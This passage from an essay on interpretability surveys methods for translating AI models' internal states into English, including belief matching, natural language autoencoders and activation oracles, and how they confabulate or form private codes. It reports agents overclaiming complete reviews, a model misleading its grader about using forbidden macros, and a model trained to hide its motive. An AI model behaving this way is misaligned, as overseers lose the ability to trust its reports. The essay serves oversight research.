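| Reading late stages of the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | What people will believe may be settled before the theft |
| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits one predictor, while a simulator only needs the video and actions | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
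| Inconsistent answers across cases | True answers fit together | A reporter could learn to produce false answers that also fit together |

In the counterexample about late stages, a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe that the diamond is safe whatever happens next. A reporter that predicts what people will believe would finish sooner than one that waits to find out about the theft, so the penalty would favor the wrong reporter.

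These counterexamples aren't equally strong. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and some clever dataset might still make direct translation the easiest option. They were unsure whether the problem has one fundamental difficulty or many technical ones. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some solution works in the worst case.

The theory shows that a translator can score perfectly on questions people can answer without being honest about the rest. It doesn't predict how often ordinary training produces human simulators.

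### Matching beliefs instead of ratings

The translator that Andreas and colleagues built never trained on ratings. It used records of machines playing games with machines and of people playing the same games with people. From these records, the researchers estimated p(z | s), the probability that a speaker in situation s sends message z. A listener who knows the context c can then work backwards with Bayes' rule:

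b(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c),

where the sum runs over every situation s′ the speaker might be in. This is the belief that the message produces. The mismatch between a machine message z and a human phrase z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[KL(b(· | z, c) ‖ b(· | z′, c))],

averaged over the situations and contexts in which the two are likely to occur. The translation is the phrase with the smallest q. Nobody's opinion of the phrase enters the formula. A phrase that people rarely use can win if it produces the right belief, whereas a method that picks the phrase people most often use in similar situations would tend to pass it over.

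Andreas and colleagues also prove that accurate beliefs lead to good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, a rational listener who hears the translation has an expected reward at most √(2D) lower than one who understands the original.

The tests covered naming colors, describing birds and steering two cars through a shared road layout when neither can see the other. In the color and bird games, the method did better than choosing a phrase at random or choosing the most likely one. The driving game was harder, and the table shows how often a listener who received a driving message could tell which of two situations the speaker had been in.

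| Translation method | Machine speaker, simulated human listener | Human speaker, machine listener |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Most likely phrase or message | 45% | 45% |
| Belief matching | 57% | 61% |
| No translation (speaker and listener share a language) | 77% | 85% |

Belief matching did best, but its score of 57% isn't much better than guessing. A simple statistical model stood in for the human listener, and it matched real people's judgments 77% of the time on this task. The model could have made errors, but the translator wasn't trained on its approval.

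In the release example, the two objectives lead to opposite choices. The agent's full state supports a 0.30 probability that the release is safe. The last column shows the KL divergence between that belief and the belief each message produces.

| Facts in the message | Rating out of 5 | Mismatch in belief |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 48 of 50 tests pass; (c) finished early | 4.6 | 1.03 |
| (a) 48 of 50 tests pass; (b) both failures are in payments | 3.4 | 0.047 |
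| (b) both failures are in payments; (d) refund tests skipped | 2.9 | 0.006 |

Belief matching picks the lowest-rated of the three messages, the one about payment failures and refund tests. By the formula above, an engineer who acts on that message loses at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound for the reassuring message is above 1, so it doesn't limit the loss on this scale.

This version of the example compares beliefs about a single question, while Andreas and colleagues compare beliefs about the speaker's whole situation. That can change which facts matter. If the state determines every fact and the facts are independent, the mismatch is the sum of −log p over the facts the message leaves out, where p is how probable the reader already thought each one was. The best message therefore contains the most surprising facts. If the agent finishes early in only 2% of jobs but skips refund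 tests in 20%, leaving out the early finish adds 3.9 to the mismatch, and leaving out the skipped tests adds 1.6. A message chosen by belief matching would include the early finish, although it doesn't affect the release. Developers still have to decide which questions matter, as in the weighted question test described earlier.

The method also needs a list of possible situations and examples of what people say in each. A driving game supplies both, because people and machines can drive the same cars. For a coding agent, developers could perhaps collect engineers' notes on similar jobs. Many internal states of a language model may have no human counterpart, in which case there would be no human examples to match them to.

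### Machines that overstate their own work

AI agents already write reports for people who didn't watch them work, and these reports are often too favorable. The agents write the reports themselves, so they aren't translations of internal states, but in both cases the reader relies on an account of something they didn't see.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

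Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this more systematically. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a payments service before its release, and report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. The researchers then checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

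Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. So 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, and about a third of the misleading ones misled by omission.

Models differed a lot in how they reported incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted that a review was incomplete or made a false claim about it. Grok-4.6 stayed silent about this in 66% of its incomplete reviews and made a false claim in only 10%, so a check for false statements would make it look much more honest than it was. The files also contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

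Research agents have similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. In the projects described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), agents reported success despite clear failures and called their work "seminal" regardless of what it contained.

Nobody knows whether human ratings cause this. None of these studies compared the same agent before and after training on ratings, and there are other plausible explanations. Models learn from published papers, in which researchers also like to present their work favorably. Developers also train agents with automatic tests, which can reward the appearance of success too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* traces part of the problem to agents that evaluated their experiments from report files they had written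 earlier, instead of from the raw logs. Errors accumulate the same way in book summaries, and this can happen without a human rater. Running the file reviews on one model before and after its training on ratings would be a much better test.

Agents don't always oversell their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows two research projects in which the agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. Seven of 11 people surveyed had expected them to cherry-pick. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five. It had been told to double-check their reports and, unlike a translator's rater, it could look at the evidence.

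### Checking translations without asking for approval

One objection to this argument is that developers can test whether a translation helps someone predict what the machine will do, instead of asking people whether it seems right. If a translator reports that an agent plans to delete a file, developers can check whether the agent deletes it. They could also train the translator on the results, which would remove much of the incentive to please raters.

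This works well when a true translation and a false one predict different behavior, and somebody looks for the difference. In the vault example, after a theft, the false translation "The diamond is safe" and the true one both predict that the camera will show a diamond. In the release example, the reassuring message may predict everything the agent does for the rest of the day, and the missing refund tests matter only when a customer asks for money back. The engineer could find out sooner by running those tests, but would need some reason to suspect they were missing.

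In the driving game, belief matching gave the machine a better idea of a human speaker's situation than the other methods did. But players completed 67% of games with both belief matching and the other non-random method, and 64% with random translations, so a developer who looked only at completed games would have had almost no reason to prefer an accurate translator to a random one. Average reward differed somewhat more, at 1.54, 1.49 and 1.35 respectively.

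Another objection is that developers know what some machine states contain, because they can give a model a secret or train it to have an odd preference. They can then check whether the translator reports it, without relying on raters' judgment. This would expose a translator that repeats whatever an uninformed observer would believe, much as the operator who tampers with the vault would expose a simple human simulator. Developers could also plant some unwelcome facts and measure whether the translator reports them less often than the others.

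Such tests mainly measure a translator's accuracy on states like the planted ones. If a translator reports 200 planted facts without an error, its error rate on similar facts is probably below about 1.5%. But facts that a model picks up in ordinary training may differ from planted ones. The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study that planted quirks in 54 small language models using seven training methods. The performance of interpretability tools on these models depended strongly on the training method, and the researchers seriously doubted that such models are a good substitute for natural cases. A follow-up experiment used quirks such as a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. A translator that finds those could still miss a habit that nobody planted, such as skipping refund tests.

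## Are translators more faithful when trained to reconstruct the machine state?

A translator can learn without human ratings. A second model tries to reconstruct the machine's state from each message, and the translator gets more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. A message that pleases people but carries no information about the state gets no reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their translators this way and called them natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input and then restores it, and here the compressed form is English text.

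These translators have found things about language models that nobody could have read from the raw numbers. But most of their specific claims are false, and the reward does little to discourage them.

### A round trip through text

The state in question is an activation, the list of numbers that a language model holds at one layer of its calculation for one token. The translator is a copy of that language model. It receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, which reads the paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers. The two train together to minimize

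L = E[‖h − ĥ(z)‖²],

where h is the activation, z is the translator's text, ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h from z, and E is the average over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The translator learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the rebuilding error is lower.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

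FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early experiments, the translator's output degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. As one of two precautions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5 before starting reinforcement learning. For each snippet of text, Claude listed the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. Claude was given the text but not the activation, so its descriptions were guesses. This initial training brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to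 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The second precaution was a KL penalty, which keeps the translator's writing close to how it wrote after training on Claude's descriptions. As with summarizers, the penalty helps keep the text readable but doesn't make it true.

### What auditors learned from the translations

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In one such case, translations of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began and before the message contained any obvious clue. The researchers therefore looked for a fault in the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

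In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The translations described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model never mentioned such a trick in anything it wrote.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide that motive. AI auditors with access to translations, but not to the training data, discovered the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without translations, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for studying activations.

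Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that, for one kind of secret, the translator doesn't just guess what text the model was reading and comment on that. They took copies of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, and gave the copies identical prompts containing none of the three words. Where the text was the same, the translations named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Identical text couldn't have revealed which word to name, so the information must have come from the activation.

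### How often the claims are false

In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, the translator correctly indicated that Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", but it also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. For the Opus 4.6 translator, about 64% of claims about the text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about specific people, places or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually still related to the topic. The researchers therefore advise reading translations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens.

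These figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, because anyone can check those. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about the model's plans or beliefs, which auditors most want.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the four translators that Anthropic released for open models. One test gave a language model only the translation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. Another asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. A separate check compared every claim in the translation with the source.

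| Translator for | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column is a somewhat harsh measure of falsehood, because the check would count a claim as unsupported even if the translator had correctly reported something the model inferred but the text never stated. But many of the errors are clear. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the translation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two sound a little like the correct name, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

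Neither of two studies found that translators' claims became truer with more training on reconstruction, which is meant to reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected they might, because deleting true claims from a translation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained translators for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, but these are between reconstruction and an index that also counts writing defects, so we know the relationship with false claims alone less precisely than the figures suggest. The two studies also used different models, judges and definitions.

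### A translator that started with falsehoods

If the reward favored true descriptions, it should correct a translator that starts with false ones. A robustness test that Lek and colleagues cite tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote the starting descriptions as usual for one run, and for the other it was told to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. After reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each translator made about 1,000 new texts.

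| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" here if it is true of the text. After training, 99.3% of the claims from the translator with the false start were implausible, yet its reconstruction score was almost as good as the normal translator's. Training also cut the normal translator's plausible claims by almost two thirds.

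Part of the explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when trying to write falsehoods, and a translator whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the text still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor learned to decode.

Training removed material that carried no information. When every starting description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the translator dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up limited space without helping reconstruction. The reward still favors keeping a false statement that varies with the activation, because the variation carries information.

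The test used a small, dated model and relatively little data, and its translators were much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. It is still strong evidence that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true claims. The more truthful Opus 4.6 translator had a lower score (0.61).

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards text for identifying an activation, not for explaining it. Suppose a translation reads, "This state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second half with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, may hardly change the score.

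They read Anthropic's deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting a related false claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. A test of proximity would produce this pattern, but a test of truth should give no credit for being close. True claims would also do best on a test of proximity, since they are on average the closest.

The mathematics points the same way. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so for a reconstruction u of length 1,

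‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u.

Several activations can lead to the same text z. If μ(z) is their average, the smallest expected error any reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, which depends only on that average. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. A translation that truthfully reports "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, as all four do, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the report, and the translator would get no extra reward for a true and informative statement.

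Šekrst and Geld's argument and this example show what the reward permits, but not how often it happens. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often for a translator for Qwen2.5-7B. In tests on 40 conversations, the translator's own reconstructor turned competing accounts back into activations, which were compared with the real ones. The translator's account produced closer activations than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it was closer only 60.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing.

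This judge could compare each account with the real activation, which no human auditor can do. But the experiment assumed that the translator's original account was true. Given how often Lek and colleagues found such claims unsupported, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, where no judge could do better than chance. The low score therefore reflects some mixture of a reconstructor that is insensitive to truth and a translator that was wrong to begin with, neither of which would reassure an auditor.

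A test in Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoids that assumption by measuring only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time, but even if it missed specific claims at the same rate, the reconstruction would depend on fewer than 8% of them. Many of the specific facts seem to have been absent from the activation, or at least very hard to recover from it. A translator that has learned to write confident, detailed paragraphs will then fill the gaps with guesses.

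### Private codes

The translator and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which a sentence encodes something other than what a human reader would take it to mean. This would be a kind of reward-model error, but harder to notice than the repeated word "verified" in the earlier example, because the text could look normal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in translations by rewording them, reordering their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it mostly depended on the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite translations while keeping their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's account, though one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%.

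Dingeto did find codes, in a much simpler setting. The texts were stories and marketplace listings made by filling in templates, so the true value of every slot was known. In all five standard training runs, the translator and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. One code used a slot whose value the machine hadn't read yet, so the sentence couldn't have reported anything in the activation.

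To confirm that these were private codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the translator. In the coded slots, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the share for true claims held up. Arnesen and colleagues similarly tested their trained debaters on a second judge. Developers could routinely swap reconstructors in this way.

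The experiment shows that codes can arise from ordinary training even when nobody rewards secrecy. It doesn't show that the released translators have such codes, and the rewording tests suggest they mostly don't. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce them.

### Which facts survive the round trip

Even a translator that made no false claims would have to choose what to mention, and a reconstruction reward favors the facts that explain the most variation in the model's activations. Consider the coding agent with four facts and room for two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pass count accounts for 30% of the variation in the agent's activations, the early finish for 25%, the payment failures for 10% and the skipped refund tests for 5%, and that these contributions are independent. Reporting the pass count and the early finish would explain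 55% of the variation, while reporting the payment failures and the skipped tests would explain only 15%. A translator rewarded only for reconstruction would therefore send the reassuring message.

With other numbers, it would send the faithful one. The reward doesn't inherently favor welcome facts, an important advantage over training for approval. But it also doesn't account for what the engineer needs to know. A fact that is critical to the release can be a minor part of what the agent's state represents at that moment.

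In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this mismatch in translators for Qwen3-8B. They tested, among other things, whether translations revealed when a book was written and which technique the model used to solve a math problem. Scores on every test rose sharply during the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but scores on these two tests fell. They suggest that information more useful to the reconstructor replaced information useful to an auditor.

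In one variant, the translator received activations from 12 consecutive positions. It copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Copying the source helps the reconstructor, but an auditor who already has the source learns nothing from it.

### Translators with an answer key

The main alternative to reconstruction is to train a translator on questions whose answers researchers already know. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model that receives activations and a question, then answers in words. A training question might be about an instruction the model had received, such as to talk about quantum mechanics. Training penalizes the oracle for a wrong answer, even if that answer would have helped a reconstructor rebuild the activations.

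The answer key is also the main limitation, because it covers only what researchers can find out another way. Training on it therefore can't rule out a human simulator. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

Oracles also confabulate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main problems, and four improvements to the training made them only marginally more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10% in either direction, and that an oracle's fabrications were harder to spot than those of a translator trained on reconstruction. If an auditor asks whether the model thought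 the user was Russian, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle can build a plausible story around it. A translator's unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, combine an answer key with open-ended text. Their translator tries to rebuild the source text from an activation. A second model then reads only the rebuilt text and answers one question about its gist and one about a detail. The reward is

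R = λ₁G + λ₂D + λ₃A,

where G and D are the scores for the two answers, A measures how well the names and numbers match the source, and the λs are weights that add up to 1. This is close to the reader test proposed earlier for summaries, with the difference that the developers actually trained on it. The table gives scores out of 1 for activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
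| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Strongest earlier method | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| New translator before training on the reward | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| New translator after four rounds | 0.59 | 0.62 |

These gains are large, but there are signs of overoptimization. The share of outputs that were mostly repeated phrases rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The same language model also provided the rewards and graded the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. In a test on clinical summaries with a different judge, the translator invented patient names far less often than translators trained directly on questions.

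Zhao and colleagues reward translators for recovering what the model read. This penalizes false claims, which reconstruction alone does not, but an auditor can usually read the source already. For the coding agent, a perfect translator of this kind would reproduce the log. It would not be specifically rewarded for reporting that the agent knew the missing refund tests were a problem.

### Changing the reward or the machine

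Flow-NLA, a method from Lek and colleagues, still uses reconstruction, but the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy activation might lie about halfway between "right" and "up". The report "horizontal" then rules out "up", so a true statement that earned no reward before now earns one. Across three models, the method kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of confabulation. The researchers acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording, because the reward depends only on activations.

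Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the language model instead of its translator. During training, small added predictors must read chosen facts from the model's activations, which forces the model to keep those facts easy to read. In the template texts, new translators then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On a real but very small language model, 44% of the words the translator reported as present were actually there, up from 6%. The protection covers only facts chosen in advance, and it wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developers maintain it.

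Bazzani and Mossing tried the most direct approach, rewarding accuracy. For the last 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each translation from 1 to 9 on how well its claims matched the source text and several likely continuations. Claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the translations became vague and hedged. One baseline translation had placed a university event at the wrong universities, while the version trained with the penalty mentioned only a "likely university setting". Summarizers trained for consistency also left out details under a similar incentive.

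### Where approval can come back in

That judge brings back training for approval, although the approval comes from a model that can check the source text. The judge was told not to reward or penalize claims about the inner state of the model being translated, since it couldn't verify them. This avoids rewarding claims for sounding believable, but it leaves the claims that matter most to an auditor as unsupervised as before. A translator might become reliably accurate about the text, leading readers to trust its claims about the model's motives even though nobody had checked them.

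Human preferences could also enter through the starting descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt to Claude "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Human feedback presumably also partly shaped how Claude writes descriptions, so a translator might inherit a bias toward tidy, sympathetic accounts of what a model is thinking. No experiment has tested this inference. The Carthage results are mildly reassuring, since training removed a sentiment that didn't help reconstruction. The false-start results are less reassuring, because they show that a distortion can survive as long as it carries information about the activation.

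People also decide which translations to believe. A translator writes a different text each time it runs, and a long transcript has thousands of activations to choose from. An auditor who keeps the most convincing translation is doing best-of-n sampling by hand and runs the same risk of selecting for persuasiveness.

Checking many translations produces false alarms even if the translator has no preference for convincing text. To estimate how often Claude suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 activations per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the translations mentioned a test. If each translation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, this rule would flag about 39% of transcripts by chance alone. To check for this, the researchers applied the same rule to ordinary coding sessions. It flagged 2 of 50, both of them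 conversations about designing evaluations, whereas Anthropic reports 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark. This difference makes it unlikely that chance mentions explain the result, but it doesn't prove that Claude believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that activations that merely registered an artificial-looking prompt would produce the same difference.

Developers make a similar choice when they decide which translator to release. If they compare versions by reading samples, they will probably favor the one whose explanations sound most like what they expect a model to think. Checking the reconstruction score would do little to prevent this, since the score was nearly the same for the translator with the false start and the normal one. Testing each version on planted secrets, like the concealed words in the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, would be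 a better way to choose.
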